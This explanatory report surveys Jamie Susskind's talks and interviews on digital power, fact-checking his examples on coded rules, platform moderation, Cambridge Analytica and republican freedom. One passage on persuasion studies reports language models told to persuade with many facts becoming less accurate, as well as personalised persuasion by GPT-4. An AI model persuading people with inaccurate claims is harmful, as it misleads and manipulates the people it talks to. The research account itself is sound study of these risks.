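# Jamie Susskind's public talks, podcasts and interviews on digital power

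## Jamie Susskind, his two books and the record of his talks

Jamie Susskind is an English barrister who writes about the politics of digital technology. Outside the courts, he is known mainly for two books, *Future Politics: Living Together in a World Transformed by Tech* (2018) and *The Digital Republic: On Freedom and Democracy in the 21st Century* (2022). Since 2018 he has presented their argument to general audiences in lectures, festival events, podcasts and printed interviews. He argues that the people who control powerful digital technology can shape what everyone else does, knows and receives. He regards this digital power as political power, and he wants the law to hold those who have it accountable.

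Two other writers on AI share his surname, so a remark about AI credited only to "Susskind" could come from any of the three. Richard Susskind, a professor, writes about how AI will affect the legal profession. In *Susskind*, Rose (2026) reported his argument that the need for human judgement will not protect lawyers from AI. Daniel Susskind is an Oxford economist who studies how technology affects jobs, and WGBH's *Living Without Working* introduces him as the writer of *A World Without Work*.

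### Career

Susskind studied history and politics at Magdalen College, Oxford, came top of his year in 2010 and joined the Bar in 2013. The fullest account of his career since then is *Jamie Susskind*, a profile for prospective clients published by 11KBW, his chambers (the group of barristers he practises with). Its praise is weak evidence because the profile is an advertisement, but it does name cases. Much of his work has little to do with technology policy. He acts in commercial disputes, in whistleblowing and discrimination claims, and in "team move" litigation, where a firm sues after a group of its staff leaves for a competitor.

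The technology side of Susskind's legal practice covers privacy, deepfakes, age checks, algorithmic discrimination and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. He represented the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, against the facial recognition company Clearview AI in a case that led to a tribunal judgment in 2025. He also advised Ofcom, the communications regulator, on its investigation of an online suicide forum. Chambers and Partners, a directory that ranks lawyers, puts him in its third band in London for both data protection and employment, and notes his expertise in facial recognition and AI. When he talks about proving that an algorithm has discriminated against someone, the subject is therefore close to his legal work. Some of his clients are regulators of the kind he would like to strengthen, though the Clearview judgment came after all the talks that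 have a date.

He has held fellowships at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and at the Berggruen Institute in California. The Bennett School's *Jamie Susskind* lists a third at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and his chambers profile also mentions Cambridge. He wrote *Future Politics* during the Harvard fellowship, according to Stanford Law School, which advertised a lunch talk on the book. The book won the Estoril Global Issues Distinguished Book Prize for 2019. His chambers say two UK Supreme Court justices have cited his work. The directory Legal 500 names one of them, Lord Sales, and describes citations in lectures, which carry less weight than judgments.

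Susskind's first book was an academic monograph, *Karl Marx and British Intellectuals in the 1930s*, published in 2011, but interviewers who mention his "first book" mean *Future Politics*, his second. He was already a practised speaker as a schoolboy, when he captained the England debating team and at one stage ranked as the best individual debater in the world.

### Three technical terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into a result, such as a loan application into a yes or a no. Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out its own procedure from patterns in many examples, so that a programmer does not have to write every rule by hand. An online platform is a service, such as a social network, search engine or marketplace, where people publish, find or trade things on its owner's terms.

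In Democracy Paradox's 2023 podcast interview *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*, Susskind agreed with the host that two of these terms, "learning" and "intelligence", are slightly unhelpful because they suggest a likeness to living things that does not really hold.

### From a map of arguments to a proposal

*Future Politics* starts from a forecast of three trends, which Susskind set out in Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018): digital systems match or beat people at more and more tasks; computing spreads from screens into buildings, clothes and bodies; and an increasing share of human life is recorded as data. Together, he said, they lead to a different stage of human existence, which he calls the "digital lifeworld". He then asks how far powerful digital systems should govern our lives, and on what terms. He presented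 this as the political question that succeeds the twentieth century's debate over the state and the market.

When an interviewer in Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018) asked for the utopian version, Susskind said he was "reluctant to give you a definitive blueprint". He explained that the book sketches the arguments various sides might use over the coming decades.

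Susskind showed the same habit in his Carnegie Council interview. He said citizens might one day vote on policy through their phones, hand their vote on the local hospital to a group of doctors and nurses, or let an AI system vote for them. He guessed that many listeners would be horrified, and said only that people would have to debate it. The host, Joanne Myers, asked whether he favoured algorithmic audits, in which a trusted third party inspects an automated system and certifies it without publishing its workings. He called the idea interesting and described it as one of many options on a spectrum.

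Even so, Susskind was not neutral, and *Future Politics* favoured a direction though it offered no programme. He told Myers that if technology develops by market logic alone, nobody should be surprised when the results are bad for democracy or justice. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Book Talk* (2018), a notice for one of his first events on the book, promised readers proposals for regaining control.

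*The Digital Republic* argues for republicanism, the theory that people are unfree while anyone holds unaccountable power over them. Susskind described the book to Democracy Paradox as a philosophy of regulation with a "menu" of laws attached. The menu includes professional duties for senior people in the industry, testing and licensing for certain products, new regulators with powers to investigate, and a broader competition law. In Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022), an event at a London law firm, he called the digital republic an imaginary future country and said he wrote the book to identify the laws that would create it.

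The two books are more compatible than this contrast suggests. In 2018 Susskind expected new ideologies to develop around technology, and in Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly* (2022) he named some of them. Digital nationalists would treat technology as a route to national greatness, digital liberals would concentrate on personal rights, and digital libertarians would want government out of the way. Digital republicanism is his own alternative to these, and an example of the new ideologies that the earlier book predicted.

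Kelly pointed out that Susskind also disclaims offering a "blueprint" in *The Digital Republic*. He left less open than before, though. In 2018 he withheld the ideal itself, while in 2022 he defended an ideal and left much of the legal detail for later. Despite the book's disclaimer, its publicity was less careful. New Books Network's *Jamie Susskind, "The Digital Republic"* offers "a plan for the digital age", and Intelligence Squared, which organises public debates, advertised "a roadmap".

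### What survives of the talks

Five interviews are available in print: those with the Carnegie Council, the Centre for Public Impact, Mishcon de Reya, Bristol Ideas and Democracy Paradox. They are the safest source for his words, though they have small flaws. Bristol Ideas lightly edited its transcript for length and clarity. In the Mishcon transcript he advocates "smaller republican principles", but he surely said "small-r".

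Most of the lectures and several of the interviews exist only as audio or video. LSE's *Future Politics* (2018) is a recording, almost ninety minutes long, of an evening with Tony Travers, a professor of government. The Institute for Government's *How will government and politics be transformed by technology?* (2019) records Susskind's conversation with Gavin Freeguard, then the think tank's head of data and transparency. Hay Festival's *Future Politics* (2019), with Katya Adler, requires a subscription. DLD's *Jamie Susskind* has a video from DLD20, the conference's 2020 edition.

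The dates of some talks are uncertain. UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Jamie Susskind*, the audio of a talk in Australia chaired by the law professor Rosalind Dixon, is undated. Town Hall Seattle (2018) released its podcast of his talk on 5 November, the day before he spoke in London, so he probably visited Seattle some time earlier.

The other audio recordings are interviews. Immediate Media's *Bonus Episode* (2019) reissued a conversation from the Science Focus podcast. Susskind discussed his second book with Johanna Weaver on Tech Mirror's *The Digital Republic* (2022) and with the writer Nina Schick on Intelligence Squared's *Breaking the Power of Big Tech, with Jamie Susskind*. He also discussed AI regulation in a 33-minute episode of the Panopticon podcast, which 11KBW launched in 2023. According to the episode's description, the EU had just passed its AI Act, which dates the episode to the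 first half of 2024.

NEXT Conference's *Jamie Susskind* (2019) consists of notes that a blogger took while Susskind was speaking. They are good evidence for his topics and examples, but not for his phrasing. According to one line, people went from thinking a computer could never master the board game Go to thinking humans would never beat the machines, within eighteen months. The notes don't show whether Susskind put it so baldly.

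The other events are documented only by notices. RSA (2019) dates his Angus Millar Lecture in Edinburgh to November 2018 and advertises a London screening the following May for fellows of the RSA, a British learned society, with Susskind there to take questions. Watershed's *Festival of Ideas* (2018) announces a debate with Sarah Ditum in Bristol, and Oxford Internet Institute's *The Digital Republic* (2023) gives little beyond a time and a speaker biography. 11KBW's *Jamie Susskind* (2024) gives only the title of a keynote at a UNESCO conference in Dubrovnik and one sentence about AI "speech" systems.

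Although there are many of these notices, they repeat book publicity and cannot show what Susskind said on the night. The RSA, Harvard, LSE and Hay all used nearly the same sentences about the great political debate of the last century, and the Intelligence Squared and New Books Network summaries share a list of reforms almost word for word.

| Date | Appearance | Book promoted | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
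| 14 Sept 2018 | Carnegie Council, podcast | *Future Politics* | Transcript |
| 3 Oct 2018 | Centre for Public Impact, interview | *Future Politics* | Printed text |
| 16 Oct 2018 | Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, talk with Lawrence Lessig | *Future Politics* | Video |
| 5 Nov 2018 (release) | Town Hall Seattle, talk | *Future Politics* | Audio |
| 6 Nov 2018 | LSE, lecture | *Future Politics* | Recording |
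| Nov 2018 | RSA, lecture in Edinburgh | *Future Politics* | Notices; the RSA screened a recording in May 2019 |
| Nov 2018 | Watershed, festival debate in Bristol | *Future Politics* | Notice |
| 2 Feb 2019 (release) | Immediate Media, Science Focus podcast | *Future Politics* | Audio |
| 19 Feb 2019 | Institute for Government, conversation | *Future Politics* | Video and audio |
| 2019 | Hay Festival, conversation | *Future Politics* | Recording for subscribers |
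| 19 Sept 2019 | NEXT Conference, talk at NEXT19 | *Future Politics* | Live notes |
| 2020 | DLD, talk at DLD20 | *Future Politics* | Video |
| Undated | UNSW Centre for Ideas, talk | *Future Politics* | Audio |
| Undated | Google, talk | Probably *Future Politics* | Mentions in biographies, including that of 11KBW |
| June 2022 | Intelligence Squared, conversation | *The Digital Republic* | Podcast |
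| 13 July 2022 (posted) | Mishcon de Reya, conversation | *The Digital Republic* | Transcript |
| 1 Sept 2022 | Tech Mirror, podcast | *The Digital Republic* | Audio |
| 2022 | Bristol Ideas, interview | *The Digital Republic* | Edited transcript |
| Undated | New Books Network, interview with Austin Clyde | *The Digital Republic* | Podcast and summary |
| 8 March 2023 | Oxford Internet Institute, talk | *The Digital Republic* | Notice |
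| 25 April 2023 | Democracy Paradox, podcast | *The Digital Republic* | Transcript |
| First half of 2024 | 11KBW, Panopticon podcast | None | Audio |
| June 2024 (notice) | 11KBW, UNESCO keynote in Dubrovnik | Title from *The Digital Republic* | One-sentence summary |

The Google talk is the worst documented of these. His chambers and NEXT Conference's speaker biography, *Jamie Susskind*, both list Google among his engagements, but neither gives a date or a title. The only book the NEXT biography mentions is *Future Politics*, so the talk probably dates from the years of that book. No dated first-hand page has turned up to confirm this.

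Some other appearances remain unconfirmed. The RSA screening is the only RSA event in London for which there is evidence. A search found no BBC Radio 4 broadcast, so the Science Focus podcast is the closest known appearance to radio. No public talk from 2025 or 2026 has been found either, but that is weak evidence that he stopped speaking. His chambers profile cites a 2025 judgment, but the only talk it gives a date for is a 2022 Leverhulme Lecture on how new technologies erase the boundary between public and private.

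### Reading the talks as evidence

A prepared talk shows how Susskind chose to summarise his argument and which examples he chose to support it. Interviews are more revealing, chiefly when a question strays from the book. At Mishcon de Reya, an audience member asked whether citizens who sit on jury-like panels to decide public questions should be anonymous. Susskind thought some anonymity might help, then admitted that he had not given much thought to the overall legal framework for such panels.

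Susskind likes to compare computer code with law. Justin Kempf, the host of Democracy Paradox, objected that law applies to everyone alike, while software adapts to each user. Susskind agreed that code can fit its rules to the individual and added two more differences: companies write code largely out of public view, and they write it for profit.

Exchanges like these are uncommon, since hosts who invite a writer to discuss a new book seldom set out to discredit it. Emma Woollcott at Mishcon called *The Digital Republic* "epic and mind blowing", and Kelly told Susskind that his case for national over global regulation had convinced him. In none of the five printed interviews does anyone speak for the technology companies or ask what the proposed laws would cost. The Harvard event may have been tougher, since it was advertised as a "robust discussion" with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.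 Few people were better placed to test the arguments Susskind had built on Lessig's idea that software enforces rules its users cannot choose to break.

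## The Future Politics talks, 2018 to 2020: how technology exerts power

Susskind described three sources of power while promoting *Future Politics*, one of which is code that its users cannot disobey. He set them out for the Carnegie Council and the Centre for Public Impact in September and October 2018, and again at the NEXT Conference a year later. Each time, he based his argument on the three trends the book forecasts.

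### Three trends and the "digital lifeworld"

Susskind calls the first trend "increasingly capable systems". In his Carnegie Council interview, his examples were lip-reading, transcribing conversation, reading emotions, and playing chess and Go. He discussed Go in more detail at the NEXT Conference, saying that the program AlphaGo Zero had beaten an earlier version a hundred times in a row, and that the earlier version had already beaten human masters.

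Susskind called the spread of computing beyond screens "increasingly integrated technology". Computers have shrunk from room-sized machines that people walked into to slabs of glass that they hold. He expected the next generation to find the division between a physical and a digital world strange. He also described an "increasingly quantified society", in which people's feelings are recorded as well as their words and movements, and the record is kept permanently or nearly so.

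The digital lifeworld depends on all three trends at once. A clever program on a desktop computer can reject a command. The same program in a car or a front door can stop a person from going somewhere, and if it also has years of data about people, it can stop some people and not others. Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that he was trying to think about ten years ahead.

One of his examples of capable systems was poor. He told Myers that a British chatbot "was said to have passed the general medical examination". The claim came from the chatbot's maker, Babylon Health. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018) gives its score as 81%, against an average pass mark of 72%, in the final assessment for trainee family doctors. But that exam isn't published, so Babylon used sample questions from the Royal College of General Practitioners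 and other public sources, according to MedCity News. The college told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that the comparison was "dubious", because revision questions don't necessarily match the range or standard of the real paper. Pulse also describes the 72% as the average mark of real doctors, not a pass mark. Susskind's "was said to" was a sensible hedge. The trend has held up much better than the example, and within five years general-purpose language models were passing medical licensing tests.

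### Rules in code

People can usually break a law and face the consequences later. Susskind borrows Lessig's illustration of a door with a "do not enter" sign, which anyone can still push open and then take the punishment. Software is more like a locked door, because it can prevent the act itself.

Susskind's favourite example is a drive to hospital in an emergency. A human driver can exceed the speed limit and explain why to a court afterwards. A self-driving car with the limit in its code may be unable to exceed it by even one or two miles an hour. The judgement about whether the emergency justifies speeding has moved from the driver and the court to whoever wrote the software, who made it long before the emergency and without knowing anything about it.

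His other story at NEXT was about Gordon Brown, who as British prime minister took gifts worth £20,000 to Barack Obama and his wife and came home with 20 DVDs of classic films. The DVDs would not play because film companies lock discs to players from one region of the world, and Brown's were from the wrong one. It is a good story about power but an imperfect example, since some players ignore region codes, so the lock made disobedience inconvenient rather than impossible. According to the conference notes, Susskind said that coded rules are hard to get around, which fits the DVDs. In 2023 he made a stronger claim to Democracy Paradox, that "you can't get a computer program to do something" its code does not allow.

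Susskind asked the NEXT audience whether they had ever taken more than their share at a buffet, dodged a fare or paid someone in cash knowing that the tax would go unpaid. He argued that a free society leaves people room to be a little naughty at the edge of the law. These examples are weaker than the hospital one. The speeding driver breaks a safety rule to save a life, which is a reason the people who made the rule would probably accept. But other passengers and taxpayers cover the cost of the dodged fare and the unpaid tax, and it isn't obvious that stopping either would take away a freedom worth having.

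Susskind summed this up in 2019 with the line "Software engineers are becoming social engineers", which he used again in 2023. At NEXT he added that too many engineers have no sense of the moral side of their work, and that they are too alike in sex and race. The slogan focuses a little too much on engineers, however, since they mostly build what their employers ask for. Susskind himself had told Myers that owners and operators ultimately control their algorithms.

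By 2023 Susskind had a real case to go with the imagined car. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter stopped its users from posting a link to a New York Post article about Joe Biden's son Hunter. Susskind said that when a user pressed the button, the tweet would not send, so Twitter was preventing the post rather than penalising it. His account does not mention that the block ended soon after. According to Lytvynenko's *Twitter Just Stopped Blocking The Biden Article It Said It Would Block*, Twitter imposed the block on Wednesday 14 October, citing its policy on hacked material. Late on Thursday it narrowed the policy to material that hackers or their associates post themselves, but the link did not work again until Friday afternoon. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, said that Friday that "straight blocking of URLs was wrong", as Fortune (2020) reported. Twitter did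 not unlock the Post's own account until 30 October, four days before the election, according to Axios' *Twitter unlocks New York Post's account* (2020).

The block also failed to stop the story from spreading. Twitter said it lifted the block because the private information in the article had already spread through the press and other platforms, according to Reuters' *Twitter backtracks, allows users to post previously blocked NY Post article* (2020). The analytics firm Zignal Labs counted about 5,500 shares every 15 minutes before the block and about 10,000 after it, according to Mediaite's *Twitter Crackdown on Hunter Biden Story Caused Massive Spike in Interest*. The block may not have caused the whole increase, because nobody knows how widely the article would have been shared without it.

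Twitter's rule was absolute on its own service but had little force elsewhere. Rival services carried the article, journalists noticed the block within hours, and a senator asked for Dorsey to testify. A car's speed limiter or a lender's scoring program attracts no such attention, so whoever controls it can keep a bad rule for much longer. Criticism pushed Twitter to drop its rule, but no court or regulator made it do so, and the company had been just as free to impose the rule in the first place.

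### Perception-control

Facebook, by contrast, let users post the same article but said it was "reducing its distribution" while fact-checkers looked into the claims. This is perception-control, and it is harder to notice because a post with reduced distribution looks much like an unpopular one.

Susskind told Myers that he counts this as power because, as anyone who has run a meeting knows, the best way to prevent a change is to keep it off the agenda. Search engines and news feeds set an agenda for millions of people, and they can set a different one for each person. He told the Centre for Public Impact that the "slice of reality" people receive will determine their political priorities.

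"Determine" is too strong, because the Post's readers went looking for an article that two of the largest platforms were restricting. Users also do some of the filtering themselves. The NEXT notes attribute political fragmentation partly to people's habit of following those they already agree with, and Susskind gave no measure of how much the platforms add to that habit.

Ranking can matter a great deal when the reader has no time to look further, as in recruitment. Susskind told Myers that "72 percent of résumés are now not seen by human eyes". The figure had already appeared in *12 Ways to Optimize Your Resume for Applicant Tracking Systems* (Abdel-Halim, 2012), an advice column whose writer co-founded a company that tailors résumés to get past such software. The column doesn't identify who produced the number. By 2016 the data scientist Cathy O'Neil had used it in a newspaper article,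 which getAbstract's *How Algorithms Rule Our Working Lives* summarises, and campaigners have repeated it since.

Later evidence suggests the share is less certain. A hiring guide from the University of Colorado Denver estimates that 75 of every 100 completed applications drop out before the hiring manager sees them, but it counts rejections by software and by human recruiters together. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* covers interviews with 25 American recruiters, 92 percent of whom said their systems do not automatically reject résumés for content or format. The sample is tiny, and a résumé company gathered it. The recruiters said many candidates get nowhere because of the volume and timing of applications. Many résumés may therefore still go unread because software ranked them at the bottom of a long list, even if it rejected none of them. Nobody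 has shown that the share is 72 percent. The notes from Susskind's NEXT talk the following year use the safer phrase "many CVs" instead of a figure.

### Scrutiny through data

Susskind argued that data gives power in two ways. People who know that someone is watching behave more cautiously and avoid what others might think shameful. And the more a company or government knows about someone, the more easily it can influence them. In 2018 and 2019 he supported this second claim with the case of Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile American voters. He told Myers that it had sent voters messages matched to what algorithms predicted they would like to hear.

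In October 2020, too late for these talks, the ICO (2020) gave a fuller account of the company in its final letter to Parliament on the affair. It confirmed much of the scandal. About 300,000 Facebook users took an academic's personality quiz, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. The company received data on about 30 million American voters and predicted their personalities and politics.

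The letter gives a much more modest account of what the company could do with all this. The company mostly used standard methods and free software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and its own staff doubted them. It used the scores to find clusters of similar voters to target, which is cruder than the tailoring to individuals that the NEXT notes describe. Investigators could not establish whether any specific campaign used the Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica is therefore a good example of scrutiny, because it shows how much data a company could take without people's knowledge, but a bad example of influence, because we don't know whether it changed any voter's mind.

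Experiments can test that directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest study, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a total of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

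They tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In the second, the researchers trained models on earlier conversations together with that information and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. In the third, a second model used all of this to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added about five times as much, raising the average shift from 8.34 points to 10.60. It also made some models less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62 percent of claims accurate when one version of GPT-4o had this instruction, against 78 percent when it had other instructions.

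This is strong evidence against the idea that persuasion depends mainly on personal data, but it has limits. Every model could read the participant's replies and adjust to them, so even the "unpersonalised" conversations were somewhat personal. A questionnaire is also a poor substitute for the years of recorded behaviour that Susskind had in mind. Finally, the participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such long political conversations in ordinary life.

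One experiment seemed to be a good counterexample until a correction weakened its result. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time, leaving out cases where the two did equally well. It also seemed more persuasive than GPT-4 without the facts, which is the comparison that matters for Susskind's claim. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error. After the correction, the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The estimate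 still favours personalisation, but the uncertainty around it runs from a slightly negative effect to a very large positive one, so the experiment can't settle whether personalisation makes GPT-4 more persuasive.

Other results give Susskind more support. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of political advertisements matched to people's personalities. The matched versions kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on decisions made with AI help, adapting advice to the user's context changed what people chose, and they noticed its influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalisation as conflicting, which seems fair. Matching a message to someone's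 personality may work better than tailoring it to their age and party, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Susskind's idea of influence included more than persuasion. He spoke to the Centre for Public Impact of "tailor-made carrots and sticks", and a lender that offers someone a worse rate because of their data doesn't need to persuade them of anything. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training for persuasion, and the developers' own later training, mattered more than personal data, which helps whoever controls the training. But the same study made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. People without a large company behind them could do the same, which fits less well with Susskind's picture of a few owners controlling the rest.

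### Voting by app, and citizens instead of consumers

Susskind discussed phone votes, delegated votes (a system called liquid democracy) and votes cast by AI. He also asked Myers which areas of policy, if any, AI should decide by itself. At NEXT he asked whether people want to get rid of politicians entirely. He raised these ideas because they had become possible, so somebody was bound to propose them.

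Susskind's own account of power gives good reason for caution about all of these proposals. Whoever writes a voting app decides which questions appear and how they are worded. An AI that votes for someone needs a great deal of data about them. Susskind also imagined, as a hopeful example, an app that would explain political issues and suggest which outcome served the user's interests, but this would be an unusually direct form of perception-control. He told Myers that those who control the most powerful technologies will increasingly control everyone else "whichever system we choose", but he did not work through what that means for each proposal.

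Susskind also did not think technology alone would determine whether power is centralised. When the Centre for Public Impact asked whether his forecast meant more centralised government, he replied that people had expected the internet, a network without a centre, to spread power out, but the economy around it had concentrated power instead. He said a community that wants local control should look for tools that support it, and that some people would suggest blockchain, a shared record that no single party keeps.

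Susskind complained that people look at technology "purely as consumers". A consumer asks whether a product is cheap and works well. He wanted people to ask, as citizens, who made the rules inside it and how anyone could challenge them. He said people have had centuries to develop a vocabulary for questioning governments but have hardly begun to develop one for technology companies. They can't even agree whether such a company resembles a state or a public utility. He wanted people to be just as vigilant towards governments that use these technologies.

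In 2018 Susskind said more about the change of attitude than about how to enforce it. He hoped that politicians would lead, and that writers would keep pressing the issue until they did. He thought the companies would be "well advised" to behave more like political bodies, with transparency, accountability and recognised principles of justice.

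## The Digital Republic interviews, 2022 to 2023: why power should be accountable

By 2022 Susskind was arguing that nobody should have to rely on the goodwill of technology companies. He gave Mishcon de Reya an example from before the 2020 US election, when two of the most powerful politicians in the country were asking for favours. Joe Biden had started a petition asking Facebook to stop spreading misinformation. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, called a meeting of advertisers and, in Susskind's words, "basically begged them to beg the tech companies".

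### Kings, bosses and Elon Musk

Susskind builds his case from older kinds of power. A republican, in his sense of the word, does not ask for a nicer king, because a subject treated well today still depends on the king's mood tomorrow. Workers need employment rights even if their bosses are kind. He told Democracy Paradox that wives needed an end to the laws that gave husbands power over them, not just better husbands. Political theorists call this dependence "domination", and it exists even if the powerful person never does any harm.

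He then applied the idea to Twitter, which Musk had agreed to buy: "the problem isn't Elon Musk, the problem is the idea of Elon Musk". The deal looked doubtful that summer, and the interviewer in Digital Trends' *The world needs a better way to regulate Big Tech's unchecked power* thought it had probably collapsed. Musk completed it in October 2022, but the argument didn't depend on his purchase, since Twitter would have had an owner anyway.

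If the owner is wise, protects free speech and removes threats promptly, users get everything they could want, but they still depend on him. He could change his mind or sell the company, and they would have no say. Susskind therefore told Digital Trends that concentrated power is a problem even if "we happen to agree with how they exercise that power".

His comparisons point to different remedies, however. Republicans wanted to abolish kings and slavery, but employment law leaves bosses in place and gives workers rights against them. Susskind mostly wants the second kind of remedy. At Mishcon he summed up republicanism as "give thy Kings law", which would suit a constitutional monarchy. The comparison with a boss fits best and the one with a slave owner fits worst, because people can close a Twitter account. Leaving is hard if everyone they want to reach is still there, but being able to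 leave gives them a check on the owner that slaves did not have.

### Can anyone be free in this sense?

In a review of *The Digital Republic*, Su-ming Khoo, a sociologist at the University of Galway, points out that Susskind takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, people are free in a choice only to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with it. Another person's good character does not count as control over that ability. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that nobody who lives among other people could be free by this standard.

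Simpson's argument starts with the state. A state that can protect citizens from one another can also oppress them, so Pettit relies on the people's readiness to resist it through votes, protests and, as a last resort, revolution. But a people strong enough to control a government is also strong enough to crush any individual. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. The slave does as he likes, but only until two of them change their minds. Pettit can't reply that the masters are good people, because he has already said that a kind master is still a master. Everyone is in a similar position, since any group of neighbours could gang up on them. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

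Pettit and Frank Lovett replied in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019). They agree that self-restraint is not enough, but deny that every possible group has the power to act. Two people who live near a park could attack a passing jogger only if both wanted to, each knew that the other wanted to, and they shared a plan. In a healthy society even suggesting the attack is risky, so the neighbours might become a threat but aren't one yet. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if nobody said a word. Lovett and Pettit make the same distinction about the people as a whole. The norms and civic groups that prepare citizens to resist a government would hinder anyone who tried to turn those citizens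 against one individual.

This answer works well for strangers in a café but is less convincing for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily organise, yet they say that such masters do not dominate him until they have the means to act together, a distinction too fine to expect a slave to appreciate.

Simpson's objection barely weakens Susskind's case against Musk. A company has a lasting will of its own, and staff and software to carry it out, so it meets even Lovett and Pettit's stricter test for domination. The objection matters more for what users do to each other. Social media lets strangers discover that they dislike the same person and act on it within minutes, which removes the two obstacles that usually protect the jogger. A law that restrained only the platform's owner would not limit this power. Susskind told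 Bristol Ideas that Twitter's design "allows for mass acts of harassment", and suggested that tighter rules on anonymity might help there, though he opposed a general rule because whistleblowers need anonymity.

### Market individualism and the consent trap

According to Susskind, the law on technology already follows a philosophy, though people seldom state it. He calls it market individualism, the view that society works best when individuals pursue their own interests, and that the state should protect property and contracts and otherwise keep out. On social media, posts compete for attention like products, and a popular falsehood can beat an unpopular truth. Susskind thinks the market approach is often fine, but he objects to it when a technology has taken on a democratic function, because he expects markets to reward selfishness over compromise there.

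His main example is the consent trap. He told Democracy Paradox that basically nobody reads terms and conditions, and that those who do can't understand them. Even someone who understands the phrase "we may share your data with third parties" has no idea what will happen to the data. Better drafting would not solve this, because the company writes the terms and the user can't renegotiate them. Clicking "I agree" gives legal force to an imbalance that the law ought to correct.

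In other areas of law, some duties don't depend on consent. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care whatever the contract says, and parents owe duties to their children without any agreement. Susskind wants technology companies to have similar duties. His criticism of relying on consent applies more to American privacy law, which leans heavily on notice and consent, than to European law. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and companies have some duties regardless of what users have agreed to.

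Susskind told Bristol Ideas that paying users for their data, as some people propose, is "completely the wrong diagnosis". One person's data is probably worth little, and people get excellent free services in return, so as a trade it is "kind of beneficial for everyone". The harms are to privacy, liberty and democracy, and they affect society more than the individual user. Payment would leave those harms in place and give people a reason to hand over more data. He offered no figures for what the data is worth, but his argument doesn't depend on the price, because even a well-paid user would have no say in what the company did next.

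### Four principles, and a limit on the state

*The Digital Republic* replaces market individualism with four principles, which Andrew Kelly listed in the Bristol interview:

- **Preservation:** the democratic state must survive.
- **Domination:** the law should reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology.
- **Democracy:** powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live under them.
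- **Parsimony:** the state should not become too powerful in the process.

Susskind said the last thing he wanted was to move unaccountable power from companies to governments. He applied this to social media on Democracy Paradox, saying he would never want the state to decide what happens to a particular post or person, only to judge a platform's overall systems. Khoo finds him "oddly ambivalent about state and public intervention", but the ambivalence follows from his republican theory, which gives the same reason to distrust a minister's discretion as Musk's.

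Susskind's own remedies may not respect this limit. His broader competition law would let regulators assess mergers by their effect on media diversity and the concentration of social and political power. Anticipating the objection that this is not really competition law, he said, "I don't care what you call it." But courts can check prices, whereas a media diversity test would leave officials plenty of room to favour owners the government likes. Simpson's point about virtue applies here, since no statute can guarantee that officials will use their discretion honestly. Parsimony is a sensible warning, but Susskind gave his interviewers no test for how much state power is too much.

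### Replacing goodwill with law

Technology companies sometimes say they should regulate themselves as doctors and lawyers do. Susskind, a lawyer, told Kelly that this misdescribes his profession. A regulator can fine him or strike him off for unethical conduct, and although lawyers largely run that regulator, government has some oversight. He would be delighted if the technology industry accepted a similar system.

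Susskind rejects companies' requests to be trusted. Facebook set up an Oversight Board that can overturn some of its decisions, and he called this a positive step. But the board exists because Facebook chose to have one, and other companies have chosen not to. He did not blame Google when its ethics council collapsed within days, because a company with duties to its shareholders and few outside rules will put profit first.

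His proposed professional duties would cover people who run large platforms or design algorithms used to decide who gets a job, a mortgage or insurance. They would have to act with integrity and be "fit and proper" for the role, as people in finance and law must. Because these duties are broad, they would apply even to products nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law. But a junior engineer could face punishment for a decision made higher up, a drawback he did not discuss. In the Democracy Paradox interview he spoke of "senior people", and limiting the duties to them would reduce that risk.

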